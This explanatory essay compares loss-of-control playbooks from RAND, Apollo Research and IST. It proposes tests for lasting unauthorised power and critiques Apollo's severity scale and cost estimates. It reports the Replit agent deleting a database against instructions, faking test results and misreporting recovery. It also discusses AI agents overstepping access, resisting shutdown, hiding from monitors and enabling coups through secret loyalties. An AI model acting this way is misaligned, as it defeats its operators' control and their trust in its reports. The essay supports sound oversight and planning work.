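# Loss-of-control playbooks: how AI systems could gradually gain lasting power that nobody authorised

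## What loss of control means and what the playbooks are

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised it, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine that would outdo people at every intellectual task and then design still better machines. For decades the subject was mostly left to theorists, but since 2025 several research organisations have published emergency-planning guides, or playbooks, that describe how control could be lost and what governments and companies should watch for and do. Part of that work concerns a slow version, in which a system gradually gains access, resources and influence without approval from anyone entitled to give it, and people then find these hard to take back.

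The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that experts disagree about whether anything like this will happen. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Agents, misalignment and control

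Planners worry most about AI agents. A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent runs commands on a computer, sends messages, makes purchases, and works through a series of steps towards a goal that somebody has set. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus, single out this ability to act as what separates agents from earlier generative AI. It also changes the consequences of a mistake, because someone may notice a chatbot's bad command before running it, while an agent may run the command before anyone notices.

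A system is misaligned when its goals, and so its actions, differ from what its developers or users intended. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the systems more accurate. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

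Directing a system means getting it to do what one asks and not do what one forbids. Correcting it means changing how it behaves after it has gone wrong, for instance by retraining it or reducing its access. Stopping it means shutting it down and having it stay off. A user can fail badly at directing an agent and still switch it off easily, and much of the disagreement over definitions comes from this difference between directing and stopping.

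Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write about loss of control at length never establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, it matters whether people still get the things they care about, such as a dependable food supply. They could lose those things through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. I think the breadth of this definition is a weakness for planning.

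According to the paper, loss-of-control scenarios in this sense have existed for a long time, so an official who must decide when to declare an emergency needs a narrower definition.

### Active and passive loss

People can lose control of an AI system in two ways. In active loss of control, the system undermines oversight by disabling a monitor, hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, which can happen without any misbehaviour by the system, people stop exercising oversight because they have come to trust the system's decisions or because rivals who delegate more are moving faster.

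*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, similarly distinguishes losing control *to* AI from losing control *of* it. It uses the Soviet Union as an analogy. Citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party, and so lost control to the political system. Meanwhile, the system developed behaviour that no participant fully controlled, and its leaders came to maintain it mainly for its own sake. The analogy is loose, but it shows that the two kinds of loss can happen at the same time.

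Much of the technical literature deals only with the active kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and discusses over-reliance on AI elsewhere, under human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is narrower still, covering only active loss that no human intended and that comes from a system seeking power. This boundary is awkward for studying gradual loss, because it excludes the most obvious slow route, in which people hand over decisions one at a time.

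### Five definitions

Five definitions matter most for the playbooks, and two of them come from public authorities. One is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its wording is in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The other is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The remaining three come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, IST and the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is the earliest of the three central playbooks.

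| Text | What counts as loss of control | Must control be beyond recovery? | Can today's failures count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Yes, read literally |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Yes, or nearly so | No |
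| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any one of seven behaviours, such as acting contrary to instructions | No | Yes |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | No | Only if they could lead to catastrophe |
| IST | A system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes | Yes, for the operator | Not while the operator can still put things right |

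The 2025 edition of the Safety Report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether its definition covered cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition includes those cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording because it is narrow, and bases its incident-response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". According to the paper, even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, but could leave people permanently marginalised.

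IST's definition depends on what the operator can do, while the Safety Report's depends on what anyone can do. Suppose a company could no longer shut down its own agent, but the firm that rents out the servers could easily cut the power. IST's definition might count this as loss of control, but the Safety Report's would not.

The bill is the loosest of the five. Six of its seven conditions don't require harm, and none requires that the failure be hard to reverse. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the paper points out that a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails is technically a case of it.

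### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported, from his posts, that the agent still deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's entry on SaaStr, the agent also produced fake data, fabricated test results and wrongly said that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier saved state. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. SFist (2025) reported that Masad called it unacceptable and announced fixes, including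 separating development databases from live ones.

The Code's wording can cover this case. The agent did what Lemkin had told it not to do, so he could not reliably direct it, and losing one of the Code's three abilities is enough because the Code joins them with "or". The Safety Report's wording cannot cover it, because regaining control took one rollback. The bill covers it most plainly, since its first condition is behaviour contrary to instructions. RAND's definition is harder to apply, because oversight did fail to constrain the agent, but losing a table of business contacts could not amount to a catastrophe. IST's definition excludes the case because the operator could revert the damage. However, if Lemkin had believed the agent's message about the rollback, he might have given up on recoverable data.

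*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, uses this same case to argue against reading the Code so literally. It pairs the case with an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The paper calls both "deviations", which do limited harm and are easy to contain, and does not count them as loss of control.

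They have two arguments. One is that the concrete loss-of-control scenarios they found in the literature all describe far greater damage. I'd put little weight on this one:

 writers of scenarios pick disasters because disasters are worth writing about, and their habits are weak evidence of what a regulatory text means. The other argument is much better. The Code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. One lost database has no such impact. The Code's recitals point the same way, with an instruction to interpret the list of risks, in case of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm. So the literal reading is available, but the narrower one is probably right.

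If every disobedient coding agent counts as loss of control, officials will get so many warnings that they start ignoring them, a danger Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf". But a definition limited to unrecoverable cases would apply only once it is too late to help. Reports of disobedient agents continue. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a similar allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

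### The three playbooks

Somani and six colleagues published the RAND report on 30 July 2025. They wrote it for governments and AI developers, and they treat loss of control as an emergency to detect, escalate and contain. They found gaps at each step. Detection relies on developers' own tests before release and their own monitoring afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. Companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough to contain a capable system. The researchers' first recommendation on detection is that governments, developers and others agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising a case.

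Apollo's playbook followed in November 2025 and addresses the problem of definition directly. Stix and her three co-authors reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions, and 12 of those were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived a scale with three degrees, running from deviation up to human extinction. Because researchers do not agree on which abilities would let a system escape control, the rest of the playbook concentrates on decisions people can already make: where to use a system, what it can access and what it is allowed to do. It closes with a theoretical argument that society will probably drift into a condition where one failure could cause loss of control. It does not put a probability on any particular scenario.

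IST's report, published in February 2026, draws on four closed-door discussions that the institute held between April and October 2025 with people from frontier AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy circles. Closed-door discussion lets company staff speak freely, but outsiders cannot check what they said. The report also draws on interviews with researchers and engineers, and on two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from the exercises that policymakers had little idea what loss of control could involve. In response, they adapt a practice from the intelligence services, which track signs of an approaching threat and issue graded warnings. Their version for AI has seven indicators and a scale of warning levels.

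The IST report makes the most definite claim that loss of control would be gradual. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think it is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously", as models exert influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. They also write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, so their forecast rests on judgement. Stix and colleagues make the weaker, more defensible claim that loss of control *can* be a "creeping problem", because it may be difficult to pinpoint when control was lost, especially in advance. Society might already be on a path towards serious harm even though no damage has appeared yet, and some small, contained deviations may turn out to have been early warnings.

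RAND's framework suits a sudden incident better than a gradual loss of control, because escalation requires an event that someone can report. Yet Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. That process is gradual, and by the time it becomes a visible emergency, the system may already have what it needs to resist the response.

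## When an AI system holds lasting power without authorisation

In a gradual loss of control, an AI system ends up with lasting unauthorised power. This means it can determine what happens, its ability to do so survives attempts to remove it, and nobody entitled to grant that ability has done so. The Replit agent destroyed data but did not gain lasting power, because its user could take back anything it still held.

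Each part of that definition gives a test. A system passes the power test if a different output from it would have led to a different result in some area. It passes the durability test if people who tried to take this power away, by changing passwords, stopping payments, retraining the model or switching it off, would fail or suffer enormous losses. It passes the authorisation test if somebody entitled to grant the power did so, knowing what they were granting. A system has lasting unauthorised power when it passes the power and durability tests and fails the authorisation test.

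An AI system's power is durable if it is hard to remove, however long the system has held it. An agent that has sat unnoticed in a company's network for a year may lose its access within a minute of someone finding it, while an agent that spent ten minutes there and made itself an administrator's account may be very hard to get out. People can't remove a system they don't know about, so hiding helps it keep its access, but only until they find it.

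This definition is a synthesis that appears in none of the three playbooks, though two contain similar wording. Stix and colleagues warn of a future system that has acquired enough access to cause loss of control, "through humans or independently". That phrase covers both access a system takes and access people give it, but leaves open whether those people had the right to give it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, one of which is "unauthorized resource acquisition". Their examples include getting into restricted software interfaces, gaining elevated permissions, recruiting people to help, and copying data out "to establish persistent capabilities". This wording includes the lack of authority and hints at durability, but it applies only to a system's own efforts. The three tests combine both passages, so they apply however a system gained its power.

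### Power and authority

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished the chance that people will obey a command from the right to issue it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) applies this distinction to companies that use AI agents. A burglar has power over the contents of a house but no authority over them. Authority can also exist without power. Albania appointed an AI chatbot called Diella as a minister, which Chin and colleagues cite as a case of AI taking over decisions "at least on paper".

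An organisation's list of who may do what is therefore a poor guide to what a system can bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, explains that a system's technical access may be wider than its authorisation, and that a system with no right to decide may influence the person who has that right.

The word "permission" is ambiguous in the same way. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but lacks permission to publish them. If that permission is a rule, the system may be able to break it. If it is a software setting, the system may be able to change it, or talk a badly informed user into changing it, which Stix and colleagues expect of more advanced systems. The log would then show a valid permission, although nobody who understood the request had agreed to it.

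Authority also depends on whether the person who granted it can still revoke it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, describes an agent's authority as a mandate to do specified things on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. Suppose a firm lets an agent place orders and later changes its mind. If the agent stops, it was acting for the firm. If it keeps ordering and nobody can stop it, the firm's earlier consent explains how the agent got its power but no longer justifies the orders, because they would go out whatever the firm wanted.

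The person who grants authority need not be able to withdraw it, as long as somebody else can, by a procedure that works. A US president cannot dismiss a federal judge they appointed, but Congress can remove the judge by impeachment, and higher courts can overturn the judge's rulings. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that edit and review scientific work. Their authority should rest on an accountable record of their decisions and should never attach permanently to particular agents. People should also be able to appeal, though an appeal is worth little if the body that hears it shares the biases of the one that made the decision.

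Withdrawing an AI system's authority is also different from switching it off. Ferreira points out that different parties can hold these two powers. When a vendor runs an agent for a customer, for example, the customer can revoke the agent's mandate and the vendor can shut the agent down. If the customer revokes the mandate and the vendor does nothing, the agent keeps its power without authorisation.

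The durability and authorisation tests overlap when nobody can withdraw a power, because such a power is no longer authorised, even if it was at first. The authorisation test therefore adds something separate when somebody could still remove the power, but only with some difficulty or loss. Most realistic cases fit this description.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Does the system determine what happens? | Would its power survive removal attempts? | Did someone entitled grant it? | Lasting unauthorised power? |
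| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent enters an outside system for a few hours | Yes, within that system | Usually not | No | Only if it leaves itself a way back |
| An agent has valid permissions that its owner can't afford to withdraw | Yes, if it uses judgement | Yes, against the owner | Yes, at first | Borderline |
| A copy runs where nobody can reach it | Perhaps only on its own server | Yes | No | Not until it can affect anything else |
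| An official seizes power with a system loyal to that official | No, the official does | Yes, against everyone but the official | No | No, the official holds the power |
| Officials always follow an AI recommendation | Yes, if they would follow a bad one | Only if nobody else can do the work | To advise, but not to decide | Borderline |

Several AI models broke into outside systems in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that no one had specifically authorised those actions. The models' developers could not have authorised them even with an explicit order, because only the owner of a computer system can grant access to it. An agent that breaks in therefore has some unauthorised power over the machines while it is inside, whatever its instructions were. That power ends if the agent loses all access when the owner closes the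 security hole, but a break-in of a few hours may be enough to give it lasting power if it has copied passwords or planted an account.

An agent that its owner can't afford to withdraw starts out with properly authorised power. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an AI system at great expense to pursue certain goals, later wants to pursue different ones, and finds that changing or replacing the system would cost too much. A high replacement cost alone is little evidence that a system holds unauthorised power. Many banks depend on decades-old software that would be very expensive to replace, and nobody thinks that the software has taken control of the bank. It carries out rules that people wrote, so it barely passes the power test, whereas an agent that chose suppliers and approved loans by its own judgement would pass easily.

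If the bank can't remove such an agent, whether the agent still has authority depends on who else could. A regulator might order the bank to take it out, and a government might cover the losses. While that remains realistic, someone can still withdraw the authority. Otherwise, the permissions on file would record a consent that no longer has any effect. The original grant may also be flawed if the owner approved fifty small permissions one at a time and never considered what they added up to.

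A copy of a model on a server that nobody can reach is lasting and unauthorised, but it may have very little power, even though it is probably what most people picture when they hear of AI escaping control. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* follows the literature on AI takeover in using "power" to mean roughly whatever is useful for a wide range of goals, such as money or technology. A copy with no money and no connection to the outside has almost none. It still needs electricity and a machine, which somebody normally pays for. If it keeps running for months, it is probably getting resources from somewhere, and investigators should want to know where.

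Chin and colleagues mention a variant in which a system runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, so there is no single machine to switch off. Suppose its owner put it there deliberately. The owner approved the launch, but nobody can withdraw that approval afterwards, and the system has no authority for what it does next. Ferreira would rule out such a launch, arguing that every agent needs an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

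### When the power belongs to a person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the main treatment of a different danger, in which an official seizes power with a loyal AI system. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. In one scenario, a country's military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state but have no clear rule for when the two conflict, so in some circumstances they carry out illegal orders. In another scenario, the head of an AI company has an AI workforce build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems pass it on to their successors, some of which are eventually used by the armed forces.

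Forethought calls such a seizure of power "wholly illegitimate", and it clearly fails the authorisation test. The army's buyers may have signed every form, but they were buying soldiers for the state, and nobody entitled to approve a private guard had done so. If the robots' loyalty was secret, the buyers didn't know what they were approving. Still, the robots hold no power of their own in this scenario, because the official decides what happens. Whether power is lasting depends on who is trying to remove it. Here, the official can disarm the robots at any time, but everyone else has lost the ability to do so.

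Distinguishing the two dangers matters because a remedy for one may not reduce the other. Perfectly obedient AI systems would not take power for themselves, but their obedience would make them useful to a coup leader as an army. This is why Forethought holds that the risk of a coup exists whether or not developers solve alignment.

A coup could still end with the AI system holding lasting power. Forethought notes that if the systems were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a time before they took power themselves. It also claims that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future. Such a system might still be enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler's death, when nobody could change the orders or stop the system. It would then fully meet the definition, even though it had never disobeyed anyone.

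### The adviser whom officials always follow

When officials accept every recommendation from an AI system, the system may be making the decisions, or the officials may be checking each recommendation carefully and finding it sound. An agency could find out which by including some recommendations it knows to be wrong. If officials approve those too, the system is making the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. Good intentions may not be enough to secure these conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* explains that delegated decisions can become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is no longer practical.

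The law gave the decision to the official, and the agency gave the system permission to advise. A system could therefore settle thousands of cases without breaching its permissions, even though it had no authority to settle any of them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the state's own authority also suffers. People accept official decisions partly because someone gives reasons for them and answers for them, and because there is a real chance of having them reconsidered. According to the paper, an agency that automates in ways that weaken reason-giving and appeals risks individual errors and also undermines the state's right to govern through law, a result the paper calls "governance by no one".

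This power could last even though the officials could, in principle, ignore the system tomorrow. If the agency has let its caseworkers go, and the remaining staff have never judged a case without help, switching the system off would leave the agency unable to decide anything. The system would then keep its power without resisting. This is a small instance of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI systems take over their roles. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who has modelled the process, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their agency, and that the loss could feel like a convenience.

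### Losing control without any AI gaining it

Chin and colleagues focus more on what people can no longer do than on what AI systems can do. They define control as setting and reaching goals. The goal must not be inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise, and reaching it by luck, as in winning the lottery, doesn't count.

They set out four requirements for control, and a heating system illustrates the first three. Someone has to be able to choose a temperature and change it later. The system has to repeatedly sense the temperature, decide what to do and act. It also has to be powerful and quick enough to cope with the weather, including a blizzard, a requirement the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the parts of a larger system must pursue compatible goals. If a delivery driver steals the truck, the company loses control of its deliveries even though the driver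 is fully in control of the truck.

AI can break any of these without gaining power. People have swamped courts with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions. A court that can deal with any one forgery may still fail when thousands arrive together, in which case it lacks the variety it needs. According to the paper, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The paper says Kiro had inadvertently received the authority to reset goals, but "access" would be a better word than "authority", because nobody had meant to give the agent a right to delete the service. Kiro had no more power after the outage than before it.

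People can also lose control at one level while keeping it at another. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even after the ship was lost, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers, who could still have reached New York.

A major strength of this account is that it covers harms the three tests miss. No AI system has power over the swamped court, yet people who rely on the court have lost something important. The account also has an answer to the objection that it would approve of a benevolent usurper. Suppose an AI system took over a country's electricity grid and ran it well. People who wanted reliable electricity would get it, so they might seem to be in control. But if the country decided to close some power stations and the system refused, the refusal would show that the people had lost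 control, because control includes being able to change one's goals. The ability to change goals plays much the same role in this theory as the ability to withdraw authority does in the three tests.

The rival view is that the danger lies in what the system acquires. Bales argues that power gained by AI systems isn't necessarily power lost by people, because "power" has two meanings. One is power over people. If a system has this illegitimately and can make people do what they otherwise wouldn't, they have lost power by definition. The other is the power to do things, which many people can gain at once. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and able to do much more, and the patients may be able to do more too. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns this second kind, because money and technology help with almost any goal, so it doesn't yet follow that people will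 lose out.

Bales sees two ways to complete the argument. AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering, or they might take scarce resources. How much harm would follow depends heavily on the systems' goals. A stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute needs very little, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, always has a use for more. A further weakness of the argument from labour and interference is that it works only if the systems are strong enough to dominate people but still weak enough to need or fear them, and it works best if force serves them better than trade. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, for which the case is still speculative.

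That makes acquisition a warning sign and not a harm in itself, but it is an important sign because acquisition can make recovery harder. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that people often regain control once they fix the underlying failure, as a driver may recover from a skid. A flood of fake evidence can't resist when a court introduces better checks, but a system that has gathered money, passwords and copies of itself could use them against the people trying to fix the problem. The acquisition view is therefore the more useful of the two for emergency planners, who can also count accounts, passwords and copies.

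When officials always follow an AI system's advice, its power grows as they forget how to do their jobs. The system acquires nothing by its own efforts, so counting acquisitions would not help. An agency worried about such a system would do better to follow Chin and colleagues and check whether its staff could still decide a case without it.

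## How Apollo's playbook grades severity and persistence

In Apollo's playbook, Stix and colleagues grade loss of control on a scale with two axes, severity and persistence, and three degrees. The scale is meant to help emergency planners distinguish between cases such as a government office that can no longer decide a case without its AI system and the much more serious case of a country whose power grid has stopped responding to its operators.

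The first axis, severity, is how many people an event affects and how badly. The second, persistence, is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which means stopping both the AI system from doing further damage and any process it has already set off. If a system releases a virus, for example, engineers might switch the system off the same afternoon, but the virus could keep spreading for two years. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, so repairing harm already done doesn't count as interruption.

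Persistence in this sense differs from lasting power. The harm from the virus persists even though the system that released it may have no power left. An agent that nobody can remove from a bank has lasting power, but if it makes good loan decisions, there is no harm to grade on the scale.

Deviations, such as the Replit deletion, are the lowest degree. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, though people can eventually contain it. Stix and colleagues' example is an AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their main example is human extinction. They point out that strict loss of control could start in one country and reach all the others, so every government has an interest in how the others handle AI.

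Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They adapted the figure from the 2011 *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which set thresholds for nationally significant events. Its threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion, which they adjusted for inflation. This was the assessment's highest economic threshold. The threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. A hacker who did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore have caused a national-level event, but Apollo's playbook would class the same damage from an AI failure as a deviation.

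### Twelve scenarios with a price

Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios in their review of 130 works and estimated the cost of 12 to see where they fall on this scale. A passage counted as a scenario only if it explained in detail, as a story or a logical argument, how an AI system could bring about some outcome. For six of the 12, they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other six they made a rough calculation. By these estimates, eight scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

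The 12 scenarios are a small sample, and they come from only eight works, two of which supplied six of them. Two entries, one bounded and one strict, appear to be the best and worst endings of a single story about an automated "production web" that people struggle to shut down. Requiring a price also favours extinction, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge is unusually clear-cut and easy to calculate. The split of eight to four therefore partly reflects which disasters people know how to price, and it doesn't show which are likely.

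They then converted each price into a position between 0 and 100:

position = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The logarithm of a number, log10, is the power of 10 that equals that number, so log10 of 1,000 is 3. A loss's score is the logarithm of its dollar value divided by 14.74, the logarithm of 550 trillion, and multiplied by 100. A loss of $1 has a logarithm of 0 and scores 0, while a loss of $550 trillion, slightly more than the estimate for extinction, scores 100. The national-risk threshold of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of about 9.15, so it scores roughly 62.

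Applied to all 12 estimates, the formula gives these positions:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Position | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64.3 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | 66.5 | Bounded |
| AI systems running the grid cause electricity shortages | $2.26 trillion | 83.8 | Bounded |
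| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86.4 | Bounded |
| A security system locks administrators out of infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89.0 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists make and release bioweapons | $14.4 trillion | 89.3 | Bounded |
| People shut down the production web, at the cost of a depression | $16.7 trillion | 89.7 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 95.5 | Bounded |
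| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Just under 100 | Strict |

Without the logarithm, the graph would be almost unreadable. On a linear scale with $550 trillion at 100, the lethal virus would sit at about 22, the electricity shortage at 0.4, and the national-risk threshold too close to zero to see.

But the logarithm also makes enormous differences look small. Multiplying a cost by ten adds about 6.8 points anywhere on the scale. The virus costs 53 times as much as the electricity shortage. The logarithm of 53 is about 1.72, so the two are only 1.72 times 6.8 points apart on the graph, or a little under 12.

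The virus estimate assumes that 25 to 35 per cent of the world's population, or 2 to 2.8 billion people, would die, and it values each life at $50,000. The result is only 4.5 points below extinction, yet it belongs to the same degree as the email assistant. "Bounded" therefore covers harms ranging from widespread anxiety about email to two billion deaths. An emergency planner can learn very little from such a broad label, and Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide it.

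The price of extinction is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a figure of $600 trillion from a 2004 book by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Posner also valued a life at $50,000. At that rate, today's eight billion people come to $400 trillion, so his total must include something else. The difference hardly matters on the graph, where $400 trillion would still be at 99.

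### The electricity estimate, step by step

In Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux's electricity scenario, utilities hand over more and more of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The AI systems impose longer and more frequent blackouts to balance supply and demand, and by 2028 some of the systems block human intervention altogether.

To quantify this scenario, Stix and colleagues assumed that the EU and the US would go without 5 to 15 per cent of their electricity for three months. In 2023, electricity sales were 2,697 terawatt-hours in the EU and 3,874 in the US. For the low estimate, they took 5 per cent of a quarter of each figure and got 33.8 terawatt-hours for the EU and 48.24 for the US. (Exact division gives 33.7 and 48.4, which barely changes the sum.) The total shortfall would be 82.04 terawatt-hours, or 82.04 million megawatt-hours.

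Stix and colleagues then priced the lost electricity using the "value of lost load", economists' term for what a missing unit of electricity costs the people who would have used it. They took a range of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour from a study of the Texas grid. Multiplying 82.04 million megawatt-hours by the low end of that range gives about $820 billion.

The playbook's explanation gives this lower bound as $0.82 billion, which is a thousand times too small. This must be a slip, because the summary line of the same entry gives $0.82 trillion, and the published average fits only that figure. The upper bound assumes 15 per cent of demand, or 245.97 million megawatt-hours, at $15,000 each, which comes to $3.69 trillion. The published average of $2.26 trillion is halfway between $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion.

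Even that error would have moved the scenario by less than one point, from 83.8 to 83.2. The misprint matters more to a reader who looks only at the lower bound. Because $0.82 billion is below the national-risk threshold, that reader could conclude that a three-month electricity shortage across the EU and the US might be only a deviation.

A more serious weakness is that the price per megawatt-hour is based on outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, each missing megawatt-hour might cost less, because people learn to cut their least important uses first, or more, because backup fuel runs out and factories close. The estimate also leaves out the political half of the story, in which China accuses the US of unleashing destabilising AI and threatens to intervene.

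The graph's uncertainty bars represent 50 per cent confidence intervals, which sounds more rigorous than it is. With only two estimates, a low one and a high one, the standard calculation returns those estimates as the ends of the bar. The bar then shows how far apart the assumptions were, and someone who started from different assumptions could get a result well outside it.

### Two estimates below the stated range

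According to Stix and colleagues, the scenarios on their graph range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, a spread of four orders of magnitude. But their estimate for the email assistant scenario is $6.32 billion a year, which is below that range. In this scenario, which comes from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, a popular writing tool gradually makes people more anxious about communicating and quicker to take offence, and years pass before everyone notices the pattern. Stix and colleagues assumed that anxiety disorders would become one percentage point more common among the 274 million adults in the US and would not increase anywhere else. That is 2.74 million more people with a disorder, each with $2,305 a year in extra medical costs.

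If the harm lasted nearly five years, the total would pass $30 billion. The story runs for years, so the playbook may mean that total. But its table of estimates gives only the yearly figure, and the same explanation doesn't work for the hacking scenario, which the playbook estimates at $3 billion, with a range of $2 billion to $5 billion. With both scenarios included, the costs span more than five orders of magnitude.

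The discrepancy doesn't overturn their main observation, that every scenario they could price lies above the national-risk threshold, but the margin is much smaller than their stated range implies. A theft of $3 billion is only about twice the threshold, while the bottom of the stated range is more than twenty times the threshold.

### One estimate for both axes

Stix and colleagues argue that cost can stand in for either severity or persistence, because worse disasters generally cost more, and so do disasters that take longer to stop. They cite evidence that costs rise with the duration of blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. But their graph uses the same dollar figure for both axes, because scenarios in the literature rarely explain how hard the harm would be to interrupt. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a single diagonal line, and the graph doesn't measure persistence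 separately from severity.

Such a graph can't show a harm as lasting but mild, or as severe but brief. Suppose the email assistant went on making people anxious for twenty years, at the same cost each year. The total would rise from $6.32 billion to about $126 billion, and the scenario would move from 66 to 75 on both axes. The harm would look more severe as well as more persistent, even though nobody would be any more anxious than before. And if an AI trading system wiped out billions of dollars in ten minutes and its owner then unplugged it, the graph would make the accident look hard to stop.

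The playbook's graph has no place for cases with high persistence and low severity, which are the important ones for a gradual loss of control. An example would be an AI system that has slowly become impossible to remove but hasn't yet hurt many people. Stix and colleagues do worry about systems like this, but treat them separately under "state of vulnerability", the condition in which one failure could cause loss of control.

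Later papers interpret the persistence axis differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence. However, no scenario on the graph scores high on one axis and low on the other, and harm that is "difficult, but possible, to contain" does not seem low in persistence. *Signals in the Noise* treats the three degrees as a scale of severity alone, and adds time as a separate dimension to cover loss of control through drift and dependency. The second reading is closer to what the graph measures.

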